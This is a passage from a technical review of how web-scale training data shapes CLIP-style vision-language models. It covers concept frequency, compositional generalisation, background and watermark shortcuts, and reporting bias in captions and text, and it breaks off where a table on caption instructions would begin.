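More frequent concepts are also likely to have more pictures in the corpus that resemble the test images. To check whether this explained why accuracy rises with frequency, Udandarao and colleagues used the pruning method from the 2023 study to remove the 50 million LAION images closest to their tests, then trained a new model. It was much less accurate, but its accuracy still rose with the logarithm of frequency. This is a correlation between averages, however, so it does not show how far individual concepts deviate from the trend, or whether common things are easier to recognise for some other reason.

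In every dataset, more than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare, and the same concepts tended to be rare in each. Correlations between the datasets' concept frequencies ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, even though the datasets were collected and filtered differently. This is evidence against the idea that mixing sources fills gaps, because a second web dataset mostly adds more pictures of what the first already had in abundance.

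Udandarao and colleagues built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog and the wormsnake. The 40 CLIP models they tested scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. Among the larger models, each additional point on ImageNet corresponded to about 1.6 more points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as ImageNet scores rose.

The relation across concepts does not predict the effect of enlarging the whole corpus. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP-style models trained on 100 billion image-text pairs with models trained on a random tenth of them, repeated ten times to keep the amount of training equal. The full set should contain about ten times as many distinct pictures of every concept, yet it raised the largest model's ImageNet accuracy only from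 74.4 to 75.1 percent. Accuracy rose more, from 40.9 to 46.3 percent, on identifying where photographs of household items came from, a task that depends on rarer material. At this scale, new pictures of common concepts seem to add little.

### New combinations

If a model needed examples of every combination of objects, no corpus would be large enough. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested CLIP on pictures and captions whose objects had each appeared in its training data, but never all together. When it had to find the right picture for a caption, CLIP did about as well on these combinations as on ones it had seen. Its success rose with the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies:

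*f*(average) = (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

If a model recognises two objects independently, its chance of getting both right is the product of its chances for each. If one object has a million pictures and the other has 100, the geometric mean of the two counts is 10,000. Another 900 pictures of the rare object would raise that mean as much as another 9 million of the common one, so the rare object is the bottleneck. Wiedemer and colleagues recommend balancing how often objects occur instead of just collecting more data.

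Their result is evidence that CLIP learns about objects separately and can recombine them, rather than only recalling similar pictures. But they counted an object as present in a training image only if the caption mentioned it, so some of the "unseen" combinations may have appeared in images whose captions left out one of the objects.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that CLIP's accuracy still depends on which things appear together in a picture. They generated 200,000 pictures, each showing an ImageNet object with another thing, and used pointwise mutual information to measure how much more often than chance the words for the two occurred together in LAION's captions. CLIP was 14 percentage points more accurate on the 5 percent of pictures with the most strongly associated pairs than on the 5 percent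 with the weakest. Larger models reduced the gap only from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

An image generator might draw unusual pairs badly, so Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of other objects into real ImageNet photographs. The gap in that test was 10 points. Both studies can be right, since CLIP may be able to recognise unfamiliar combinations, but less reliably than familiar ones. Finding the right picture among a few thousand, with ten attempts allowed, is also an easier test than naming an object correctly the first time.

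### Coverage and generalisation

On one reading of this evidence, put forward by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in 2024, web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of performing well outside the training domain. CLIP trained only on photographs struggles with drawings about as much as ImageNet models do, and it overcomes this by training on drawings.

On the other reading, the convergence claim predicts this, because drawings are part of the world and a growing corpus will come to include them. A model that has learned how a drawing of a violin relates to a photograph of one has learned a real pattern in the world, even if it needed drawings to learn it. People have also seen many drawings before they take part in an experiment with sketches.

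The two readings are consistent about what happened to CLIP but have different implications for how to use its test scores. If CLIP had become robust in general, a high score on sketches would suggest good results on other unfamiliar material. The fall to 17.81 percent suggests that the score is mostly evidence about sketches and similar drawings. That limits what one can conclude from the tests, but it isn't evidence against using web data to learn about sketches.

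The domains that matter for the convergence claim are therefore those the web does not cover, and the rendition tests are poorly suited to finding them. DomainNet, which supplied five of the seven, was itself collected from the web, so a style that nobody uploads would be missing from both the test and the training data.

Having similar pictures in the corpus also doesn't guarantee success. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) took models pretrained on web data, trained them further on labelled pictures in several styles, and tested them on another style. A test picture's similarity to the nearest LAION image predicted accuracy only weakly. The closeness of the original CLIP model's match between the picture and its category name predicted accuracy much better. Accuracy was close to zero for the worst matches and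 nearly perfect for the best. This measure is close to a test of whether CLIP already recognised the picture, so it doesn't explain why CLIP learned some things and not others. It does show that further training rarely made up for what pretraining had missed.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) built *LAION-C*, a robustness test whose images are meant to be unlike anything on the web. An older test used blur, noise and compression, all of which are common in LAION. The new one uses six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of tiny unrelated pictures or covering it with stickers. One large model, trained on two billion LAION pairs and then on ImageNet, sorted undistorted photographs into 16 categories with 99.8 percent accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 45.2 percent on the mosaics and 24.6 percent on the stickers, compared with about 6 percent for guessing. After training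 on distorted images, it reached 80.6 and 67.4 percent, so the distortions had not destroyed the information it needed.

These drops fit the view that models depend on coverage, but the comparison with people fits it less well. Li and colleagues showed the same kinds of image to 19 people in a laboratory. The best model roughly matched the best person on three distortions and clearly did better on the other three. If the distortions really are as rare online as Li and colleagues intended, coverage alone can't explain the models' performance. The models made different mistakes from people, and Li and colleagues think the models probably relied partly on the background. Li and colleagues applied the distortions to ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the test covers unfamiliar distortions but not subjects that are rare online.

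## Background and object shortcuts learned from web images

Most of the tests on which CLIP beats ImageNet models target the weaknesses of ImageNet models. They can show that CLIP avoids ImageNet's shortcuts, but not whether it has learned others from the web. Suppose ImageNet models recognise cows by the grass around them, and a web-trained model recognises them by their ear tags. On pictures of tagged cows on a beach, the ImageNet models will fail and the web-trained model will succeed, even though it hasn't learned what a cow looks like either. To reveal its shortcut, the test would need pictures of cows without tags.

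### A test built from CLIP's errors

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built such a test for CLIP in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They took animal names from ImageNet's categories and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photos of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. After discarding mislabelled, damaged and cluttered pictures, they labelled each remaining background by hand as snow, grass, water, sky or one of ten other types.

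They then had one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, name the animal in each photo, choosing from all 1,000 ImageNet categories. In such names, ViT stands for vision transformer, a type of network. The letter gives the network's size (B for base, L for large), and the number is the width in pixels of the patches it divides an image into. Wang and colleagues kept an animal if the model's accuracy on it differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. Photos with the highest-accuracy background became the animal's easy group, and those with the lowest became its hard group. The finished dataset, CounterAnimal, has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photos of 45 animals.

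The model recognised 97.6 percent of polar bears on snow but 70.9 percent of those on grass. Its accuracy on vultures fell from 87.8 percent against the sky to 41.8 percent in trees, and on dung beetles from 56.9 percent on earth to 17.0 percent on someone's hand. Its average accuracy across the 45 animals was 67.1 percent on easy photos and 37.0 percent on hard ones.

The easy backgrounds are usually the more common ones online. Wang and colleagues used a search tool for web training images and counted 17 pictures of polar bears on snow and one on grass. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 kinds of animal they checked, although many of the counts were very small.

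Other CLIP models also did worse on the hard photos. The table gives average accuracy in percent for some of them and for one ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet.

| Network | Training data | Easy | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 80.4 | 64.2 | 16.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9 | 63.3 | 17.6 |
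| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |
| Classifier ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |

Increasing LAION from 400 million pairs to two billion narrowed the gap by less than a point for ViT-B/16 and by 1.6 points for ViT-L/14. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger dataset has the same biases, as would be expected if the added pairs were collected the same way. Larger networks and curated data made more difference. On LAION-2B, the gap fell from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14. DataComp-1B, which is smaller but more strictly filtered, gave smaller gaps than LAION-2B for both networks.

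The gap can narrow without a model relying less on the background. Every CLIP model in the table made between 1.7 and 1.9 times as many errors on the hard photos as on the easy ones. The larger and better-trained models made fewer errors on both groups, which alone narrows the gap in points. Wang and colleagues also compared the models by effective robustness, which adjusts for differences in general accuracy, and still found that model size and data quality helped more than the amount of data.

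### What the gap measures

On hard photos, the ImageNet classifiers did better than CLIP models with the same accuracy on easy photos. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, for example, scored 85.4 percent on easy photos and 70.3 percent on hard ones, nearly 5 points below the ImageNet classifier in the table. This reverses the usual result, but the comparison has the same flaw as the older tests, with the roles swapped. A CLIP model's errors determined which photos counted as hard, and an ImageNet model makes partly different errors. The ImageNet classifiers had also trained on labelled photos of exactly these animals.

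Wang and colleagues made a second version, CounterAnimal-I, which compares a different pair of backgrounds for many of the animals. The ImageNet ViT-B/16 lost 18.4 points on it, up from 10.0 on the original, while the CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B lost 16.5, down from 20.0. Which model loses more accuracy therefore depends on which backgrounds the test compares. Both kinds of model lost accuracy on both versions, so some of what makes the hard photos difficult affects both kinds.

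Wang and colleagues used one model to choose the best and worst backgrounds, which also exaggerates that model's gap because some differences between small groups of photos are due to chance. Its gap was 30.2 points, larger than any in the table, but fell to 23.5 when they replaced their single caption template with the 80 that OpenAI recommends. They acknowledge that their selection had overfitted, mainly to the template. However, the other models were not used in the selection, and their gaps are too large and consistent to be explained by chance.

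A more serious objection is that the photos in the hard groups may be harder for reasons other than their backgrounds. For example, Wang and colleagues found slightly more web pictures of Arctic foxes on grass (26) than on snow (23), yet the original model recognised 67.5 percent of those on snow and 26.1 percent of those on grass. Arctic foxes are usually white in winter and brown in summer, so a fox on grass tends to look different from a fox on snow. Ptarmigans, another CounterAnimal species with a large gap, change colour in the same way.

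Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested the objection by removing the backgrounds. They used software to outline the objects in each photo, replaced everything outside the chosen outline with grey, and cropped the picture to what remained. The gap for a CLIP ViT-L/14 fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points, but it should have disappeared if backgrounds caused all of it. They had used the correct answer to choose the outline that showed the animal, but the gap was almost the same, 8.8 points, when they chose the outline without using the answer. They conclude that the hard photos are probably harder in other ways too. Cropping also makes the animals larger, so even the 6 or 7 points that disappeared may not all be due to the background.

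*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) attributes even less to backgrounds. Its method blocks a model's access to one region of a picture at a time and measures how much this weakens the match with a caption. The paper applies this to CounterAnimal photos that a CLIP ViT-B/16 mislabeled. The model misclassified 32.1 percent of the easy photos and 46.6 percent of the hard ones, but the background was the main source of the wrong label in only 6.2 and 7.3 percent of these errors. Background errors therefore affected 2.0 percent of all easy photos and 3.4 percent of all hard ones, which would explain only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

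These figures probably understate the role of backgrounds, because a familiar background can also help a model give the right answer. Suppose a model can hardly tell two species apart but has learned that one of them lives near water. It will identify that species correctly beside a river but confuse the two in a field. The method would attribute the error in the field to the animal's appearance, even though the model got the other photo right because of the river. Agarwal and colleagues show one such case, a water ouzel, a bird of fast streams, that CLIP recognised by the surrounding water.

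They also tested the same objects against different backgrounds. They took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 categories and had an image-editing model place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a kitchen and a railway track. CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, with drops ranging from almost nothing in some categories to more than 50 points in others. Edited pictures can look odd, and the editing may have altered some of the objects, but this method avoids the problem of the arctic fox's summer coat. Together with the masking experiment, the test suggests that CLIP relies on backgrounds, though CounterAnimal's gaps overstate how much.

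### Why informative captions may not be enough

Xue and colleagues had argued that CLIP's training gives more weight to an animal than to its background when captions describe the animal. Wang and colleagues use nearly the same mathematical model but let the background be more prominent than the animal. Call its relative prominence μ. As before, *p* is the probability that the background points to the right label, and σ² is the variation among animals with the same label. If the background itself varies little, accuracy on pictures with a misleading background is at most about Φ(κ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

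κ = (σ² + 2 − 2μ*p*) / (σ(1 + σ²))

If σ is 1 and *p* is close to 1, this simplifies to κ = (3 − 2μ)/2. Setting μ to 1 gives the 69 percent accuracy that Xue and colleagues derived. Accuracy falls to 50 percent at μ = 1.5 and to 31 percent at μ = 2. The two theories therefore differ mainly in their assumptions about how much of the picture the background takes up.

Wang and colleagues also trained existing CLIP models further on pictures of objects against coloured backgrounds, where most pictures in each category had the same background colour. Models trained with CLIP's own method were no more robust to a change of background colour than ordinary classifiers, even when the captions named both the object and the colour.

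### A comparison of 194 models

CounterAnimal covers only animals and backgrounds. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested other shortcuts on 194 public CLIP-type models. The models had 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training). Their 24 training datasets ranged from 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs.

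In one of their tests, CelebA, the model has to decide whether a celebrity has blond hair. Gender is the potential shortcut, since few of the blond celebrities in the dataset are men. The other test, UrbanCars, comes from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* by Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023). Each picture shows a car pasted onto a town or country background with a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The model has to decide whether the car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup truck. For each of the two car types, the background and the second object can each match the car or not, which gives eight groups of pictures.

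Sarridis and colleagues report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups *g* of (correct answers in *g* / pictures in *g*)

A model's average accuracy can hide a shortcut if few pictures expose it. Li and colleagues trained a network on UrbanCars pictures in which the background and the accompanying object each matched the type of car 95 percent of the time. The network scored 97.6 percent on pictures with the same proportions, but only about 28 percent when both cues were misleading. The 194 models were not trained on these pictures, so any shortcut they used must have come from their web data.

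The table shows how closely the models' rankings on a test matched their rankings by size or amount of training data. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were better at ordinary recognition but not on UrbanCars. Models trained on larger datasets tended to do better on all three tests. Larger models often differ from smaller ones in other ways too, so Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons in which only network size changed. On average, the larger network's accuracy was 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, while its worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 4.2 points lower.

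The results behind that average vary widely. The larger network did better on UrbanCars in 12 comparisons and worse in 13. For CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, worst-group accuracy was 72.8, 48.8, 70.0 and 78.4 percent, in order from the smallest network to the largest. These results are stronger evidence that size does not reliably help on this test than that it hurts.

Data quality seemed to matter more. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, whose image-text pairs were selected for quality by a filtering network, averaged 78.7 percent on the worst UrbanCars group. Models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which Sarridis and colleagues describe as unfiltered, averaged 54.1 percent. They attribute the difference to curation alone, but the two groups of models may also have differed in design. Other pairs of datasets showed no such effect on UrbanCars. Models trained on DataComp-1B and on CommonPool-1B, described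 as filtered and unfiltered selections from the same source, both averaged 62.0 percent. On CelebA, however, the models trained on the filtered data did much better, with 81.1 percent compared with 52.7. The effect of filtering evidently depends on what the filter removes, and a filter that improves captions may leave the backgrounds unchanged.

### Why the two studies disagree

Wang and colleagues found that larger models helped and larger datasets barely did, while Sarridis and colleagues found nearly the opposite. The disagreement about data is easier to explain, because the two studies compared datasets of different sizes. Wang and colleagues mostly compared models trained on 400 million pairs or more. Sarridis and colleagues included much smaller datasets, and most of the improvement occurred among these. Average worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 21.2 percent for models trained on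 13 million CommonPool pairs, 40.7 percent for 128 million and 62.0 percent for a billion, but 60.8 percent for 12.8 billion. The models trained on 13 million pairs recognised only 3.8 percent of ImageNet pictures, so they had barely learned to recognise objects. Between LAION-400M and LAION-2B, which Wang and colleagues compared, the average rose only from 60.3 to 62.2 percent. These averages mix different networks, but they are consistent with the CounterAnimal result.

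The studies may disagree about model size because CounterAnimal varies only the background, while UrbanCars pictures can have two misleading cues, the background and a second object. When only the background was misleading in UrbanCars, accuracy rose with model size (correlation 0.49), as it did on CounterAnimal. The correlation was 0.25 when only the second object was misleading and 0.16 when both were. The correlation between accuracy and dataset size stayed between 0.50 and 0.61 in all three groups.

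The tasks also require different skills. Choosing among 1,000 categories requires telling similar animals apart, and a larger network that does this better will be more accurate against any background. Telling a sedan from a pickup truck is easier, so general skill can improve accuracy less. Worst-group accuracy is also low for a model that favours one of the two answers regardless of the surroundings. This bias depends on the wording of the captions. When Sarridis and colleagues used 80 caption templates instead of one, the correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19, and the correlation for dataset size rose from 0.41 to 0.49.

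The edited pictures from Agarwal and colleagues allow a third comparison. Multiplying a model's error rate by the share of its errors that came from the background gives the percentage of all pictures it misclassified because of the background. This was 6.8, 6.5 and 6.8 percent for three networks trained on LAION-2B, from ViT-L/14 to the much larger ViT-bigG/14, and 5.9 percent for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B. Model size and curation both made little difference in this test, although Agarwal and colleagues recommend curated data over larger models.

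### The watermark on cartons

Li and colleagues found a watermark shortcut in ImageNet's "carton" category, which covers cardboard boxes. Many of the category's training photos have a Chinese watermark across the centre naming a box factory or a contact at one, but none of its test photos do. ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, recognised only 48 percent of the test cartons, compared with 76 percent accuracy over all categories.

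To test whether the network relied on the watermark, Li and colleagues added a transparent watermark to every ImageNet test picture. It repeated the Chinese word for "shortcut" rather than the text of any factory's watermark. The network's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points, but its accuracy over all categories fell from 76.1 to 49.4 percent, partly because it labelled other things as cartons.

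CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's labels, but its accuracy on cartons also rose when the pictures had a watermark. The increase was 12 points for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and for the same network trained on LAION-400M, and 16 points for a larger network trained on LAION-2B. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION too, which probably explains the increase. The category has only 50 test pictures, so the difference between 12 and 16 points is two pictures, but the larger network still had the shortcut after training on five times as much data.

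The watermark affected CLIP much less than ResNet-50. Averaged over all pictures, it raised the probability that ResNet-50 assigned to "carton" by 7.6 percentage points, but raised CLIP's by at most 0.03. For CLIP, the watermark seems to have been extra evidence when a picture already looked like a carton. This is roughly what dilution predicts, since watermarks appear on pictures of many other products on the web. But dilution did not remove the cue for cartons, presumably because many carton pictures on the web come from sellers who add watermarks.

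All of these tests start from a shortcut someone already suspected. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, searched more broadly by breaking CLIP's image representations into thousands of components. They looked for components that contributed unusually strongly when CLIP confidently gave a picture the wrong label. They inspected these by hand and found more than 220 failure cases. Some came from misleading visual cues, and others from writing in the picture or words with two meanings, such as "crane". Larger models were better at telling true examples from misleading ones.

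Dreyer and colleagues also found that misleading visual cues affected CLIP's matching of pictures with captions less than they affected ordinary classifiers trained on its representations. One of these classifiers used the representations of a CLIP model for skin images to detect melanoma. Adding a red tint to the pictures lowered its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5 to 59.9 percent and raised its accuracy on other lesions from 68.1 to 82.8 percent. Further training on a small dataset can therefore turn a harmless feature of a web-trained model's representation into a shortcut.

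### True correlations that mislead

The watermark is a dataset artifact because it comes from how box factories publish their photographs and would not help anyone recognise cartons in a warehouse. Polar bears do live on snow and ice, so their association with snow is world-real and would also appear in an aerial survey or in photographs taken at random times and places in the Arctic. Using snow to identify the animal is still a shortcut, because a polar bear can also stand on grass.

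Web photographs may exaggerate the association, and a more representative sample would correct the exaggeration. But even a perfect sample of the world would contain far more polar bears on snow than on grass, and a model that learned from it as well as possible would use the snow. Suppose that a photograph is equally likely to show a polar bear or a brown bear, that 95 percent of polar bear photographs and 10 percent of brown bear photographs show snow, and that the rest show grass. Suppose also that the animal's appearance is 10 times as likely for a polar bear as for a brown bear, perhaps because the picture is blurred. If appearance and background are independent for each species, Bayes' rule gives these odds in favour of a polar bear:

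on snow: 10 × 0.95/0.10 = 95 to 1

on grass: 10 × 0.05/0.90 ≈ 0.56 to 1

The best guess for this animal on grass is therefore "brown bear", even though it looks more like a polar bear. This guess is right more often than not, but it is wrong for every similar-looking polar bear on grass. A model that ignored the background would classify those bears correctly but make more errors overall.

If the picture were clearer, so that the appearance was 100 times as likely for a polar bear, the answer on grass would change to polar bear, at odds of about 5.6 to 1. This may partly explain why more accurate models have smaller gaps on CounterAnimal. When a network recognises the animal's features better, the snow can decide fewer of its answers even if the network gives the snow exactly the same weight as before.

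CLIP's errors on polar bears are therefore not evidence against the convergence claim. A model could make these errors even if the strong form of the claim were true and it had learned only patterns that hold in the world. Expecting polar bears on snow is useful for sorting pictures from Arctic wildlife cameras but can mislead a model used to sort zoo photographs. Associations between gender and occupation raise the same problem, since even an accurate proportion can mislead about an individual.

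One remedy is to balance the corpus so that each animal appears equally often on each background. In the example, snow would then not help the model predict the species, so the model would have to rely on the animal's appearance. But balancing makes the corpus less like the world, and the model would do worse on blurred photographs from the Arctic.

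## What people leave out when they write

Photographs of polar bears on snow are common partly because that is where polar bears often are. Text can differ from the world much more than photographs do, because people rarely write down what their readers already know. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) uses the term *reporting bias* for the gap between how often things occur and how often people write about them.

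### Murder and breathing

Gordon and Van Durme took word counts from roughly a trillion words of web text that Google had collected by about 2006. "Murdered" occurs 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times, "hugged" 610,000 times and "blinked" 391,000 times. If these counts matched how often people do these things, people would murder about four times as often as they breathe. People also write "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time".

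For traffic accidents, Gordon and Van Durme could compare the text with official figures. In 2006 the United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, but the web text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often. That is about 2.7 mentions per motorcycle crash and 7,300 per plane crash. The comparison is rough because the text also covers other countries and years, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

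They explain the bias partly through the philosopher Paul Grice's view that conversation is cooperative and governed by maxims. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Nobody writes "I paid for the book and then I owned it", because the second half follows from the first. The other cause is that people write about what interests them, so a report on a forest fire gives the number of homes destroyed but not the number of chipmunks killed.

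The effect on a corpus can be written as a product. If *W* is how often something occurs in the world, *r* the chance that a writer mentions it when it does, and *T* how often it appears in text, then for any two things *a* and *b*

*T*(*a*)/*T*(*b*) = *W*(*a*)/*W*(*b*) × *r*(*a*)/*r*(*b*)

In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" appears about 4.3 times as often as "yellow banana". Suppose that nine in ten of the bananas people write about are yellow and the rest are green. Writers must then be about 39 times (4.3 × 9) as likely to mention a banana's colour when it is green as when it is yellow.

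The formula does not include the size of the corpus, so a larger sample does not correct the ratio, as with any selection error. Mixing sources helps only if their values of *r* differ. Writers' interests do differ between sources, and Gordon and Van Durme expect the bias to vary between encyclopedias, novels and newspapers. Adding recipes to a corpus of crime reports would therefore make murder less prominent. But the writers of both assume the same common knowledge, such as the fact that people breathe, and leave it out. Reporting bias is therefore a good candidate for a regularity that would count against the strong form of the convergence claim.

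### The colour of a banana

Researchers have used colours to test whether the bias in a corpus becomes an error in a model. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked crowd workers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours. They divided the objects into those with one typical colour (such as carrots), those with a few (such as apples) and those that can be almost any colour (such as shirts).

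As expected, writers in the books mentioned colour less often for single-colour objects, putting a colour word directly before the object in 5.6 percent of mentions, compared with 20.3 percent for any-colour objects. Paik and colleagues then had language models complete sentences such as "Most apples are". For each object, they ranked the colours by the models' answers, by the workers' ratings and by the counts from books, and measured how well the rankings agreed on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In all three groups, the models' rankings scored about 0.63 against the books' rankings, but only 0.40 to 0.43 against the workers'.

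Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias inherently limits models trained only on text. They also tested CLIP's text network, which learned from captions paired with images. A small classifier trained on its representations of 311 objects predicted the colours of other objects with an agreement of 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the best text-only model. Training with images evidently supplied some of the colour information that writers had left out.

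A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with much larger models in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* The text-only models in the first study had at most 1.5 billion parameters, while GPT-3 had about 175 billion and Google's PaLM had 540 billion. Each model received five solved examples before naming an object's typical colour. On single-colour objects, always choosing the colour most often paired with the object in books gives 43.9 percent accuracy. Four versions of GPT-3, from smallest to largest, scored 19.7, 32.3, 53.5 and 82.3 percent, and the largest PaLM scored 80.8 percent. Liu and colleagues examined ten of the largest PaLM's errors and found only one clear mistake, a red picnic basket.

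The studies differed in their prompts as well as in model size. Paik and colleagues gave their models no examples in the comparable test. Without the five examples, the largest PaLM got only 53.0 percent of the single-colour objects right, and its answers agreed more with the books (0.66) than with people (0.42). With the examples, its agreement was 0.57 with the books and 0.63 with people. The model seems to have learned both how people write about objects and what colour the objects are, and the examples made clear which of the two the question was about. But examples alone don't explain the improvement, because the smallest GPT-3 did no better with them.

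Larger models may succeed because some texts state the fact directly. A sentence such as "bananas turn yellow as they ripen" is rare beside thousands of mentions of green bananas, but it is much better evidence about bananas in general. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may use such longer passages, or may learn how words like "most" change what a sentence implies. They counted only colour words next to the object, and in books rather than in the models' training data, so they could not tell which explanation is right. In either case, the corpus contained the information, but in skewed proportions. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), a similar skew towards unusual events makes it harder for models to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

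### Four things that captions omit

Other texts can supply what one sentence omits about bananas in general, but if the caption of a particular photograph doesn't mention that the cat is to the left of the dog, no other text is likely to. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) used Grice's maxims to predict four kinds of information that captions would lack.

People who write captions often leave out spatial relations. "A cat left of a dog" implies that the position matters, which it usually doesn't, and leaves unclear whether "left" is from the viewer's side or the dog's. They also leave out time, because what happens next is either too obvious to write, such as a thrown ball falling, or a guess. Exact counts take effort and seldom matter, so people write "a group of cats". They also have no reason to use negation, such as "no parrots" for a picture of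 a dog and a cat, because almost everything is absent from any picture.

To check the prediction, Kamath and colleagues searched the two billion captions of LAION-2B for words such as "left of", "before", "two" and "not". They read 100 matches of each kind and discarded those that did not describe the picture in the relevant way, such as "jeans under $25". They estimate that 0.1 percent of the captions contain spatial relations, 1.7 percent counts, 0.1 percent negations and 0.2 percent relations in time. For comparison, 3.2 percent contain the word "black".

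These shares are small, but 0.1 percent of two billion is two million captions, which would be plenty for learning to recognise an animal. Kamath and colleagues give two reasons why it may not be enough. First, black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, but "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, so examples of one teach little about the other. Second, CLIP's training only requires it to tell a picture's caption from the captions of other pictures. If no other caption in the batch mentions a cat and a dog, CLIP can pick the correct caption without using the word "left".

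They tested models on a multiple-choice task for each kind of information. The table gives accuracy in percent. The CLIP row covers five network sizes trained on LAION. The other models generate text about an image. Of these, only LLaVA and Molmo have training data that outsiders can inspect. People scored 100 percent on every task.

| Model | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
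| CLIP | 26.0–30.6 | 43.4–64.1 | 11.5–13.2 | 52.0–59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 |
| o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

CLIP did best on counting, the kind of information its training captions mention most often, though the counting pictures also came from LAION. On negation it did worse than guessing. Each question offered four captions of the form "a photo of a car that is not red". Only one was correct, because the other three denied something true of the object. A model that ignores "not" matches the attribute to the picture, so it usually picks one of the three wrong captions. Kamath and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy on negated attributes was about 100% minus its accuracy on the same attributes without "not", as one would expect if it ignored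 the word.

### Scaling curves

Kamath and colleagues also tested whether these skills improve with scale, using 32 OpenCLIP models (public versions of CLIP). The models differed in network size, in how many LAION pairs they were trained on (80 million, 400 million or two billion), and in how many examples they processed in total, counting repeats (3, 13 or 34 billion).

The error rate on ImageNet fell steeply as the computing power used in training increased, but the error rate on spatial relations and time did not fall. The error rate on negation fell very slightly and remained around 87 percent. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching people would require several orders of magnitude more computing power. The pattern was the same when only the size of the network or only the amount of data changed.

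The paper's claim that this proves scale alone cannot fix the problem is stronger than its evidence. The paper acknowledges that scaling trends can break at much larger scales. The temporal test has only 200 questions with two options each, so chance alone moves a score by about 3.5 points and could hide a small improvement. The curves also cover only one training method on one family of datasets. Among the models that generate text, LLaVA-1.5's spatial accuracy rose from 37.6 to 61.7 percent when the network grew from 7 to 13 billion parameters, although its accuracy on the other three tasks hardly changed.

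Adding more languages did not help much either. A CLIP model trained partly on captions translated into English scored 4 points higher than the corresponding English-only model on negation, but lower on the other three tasks. Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of all languages omit this information. One pair of models is little evidence for such a general claim, but Grice's reasons for leaving things out do not depend on the language.

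*Bi-MCQ* (2026) instead argues that CLIP-style models fail on negation because of how they compare images with texts. It notes that earlier attempts to add captions with negations to the training data did not solve the problem. The argument is compatible with part of Kamath and colleagues' account. A model that can match pictures to captions without using the word "not" will not necessarily learn what the word means from more captions that contain it.

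### Asking people for what they omit

If people leave information out by habit, they should include it when asked. Kamath and colleagues paid workers to caption the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. Three sets came from existing datasets: COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs; the LLaVA-1.5 training set; and PixMo, the Molmo training set. They wrote the fourth themselves, and it asked for all four kinds of information. The table gives the percentage of captions that contained each kind under each set of instructions.

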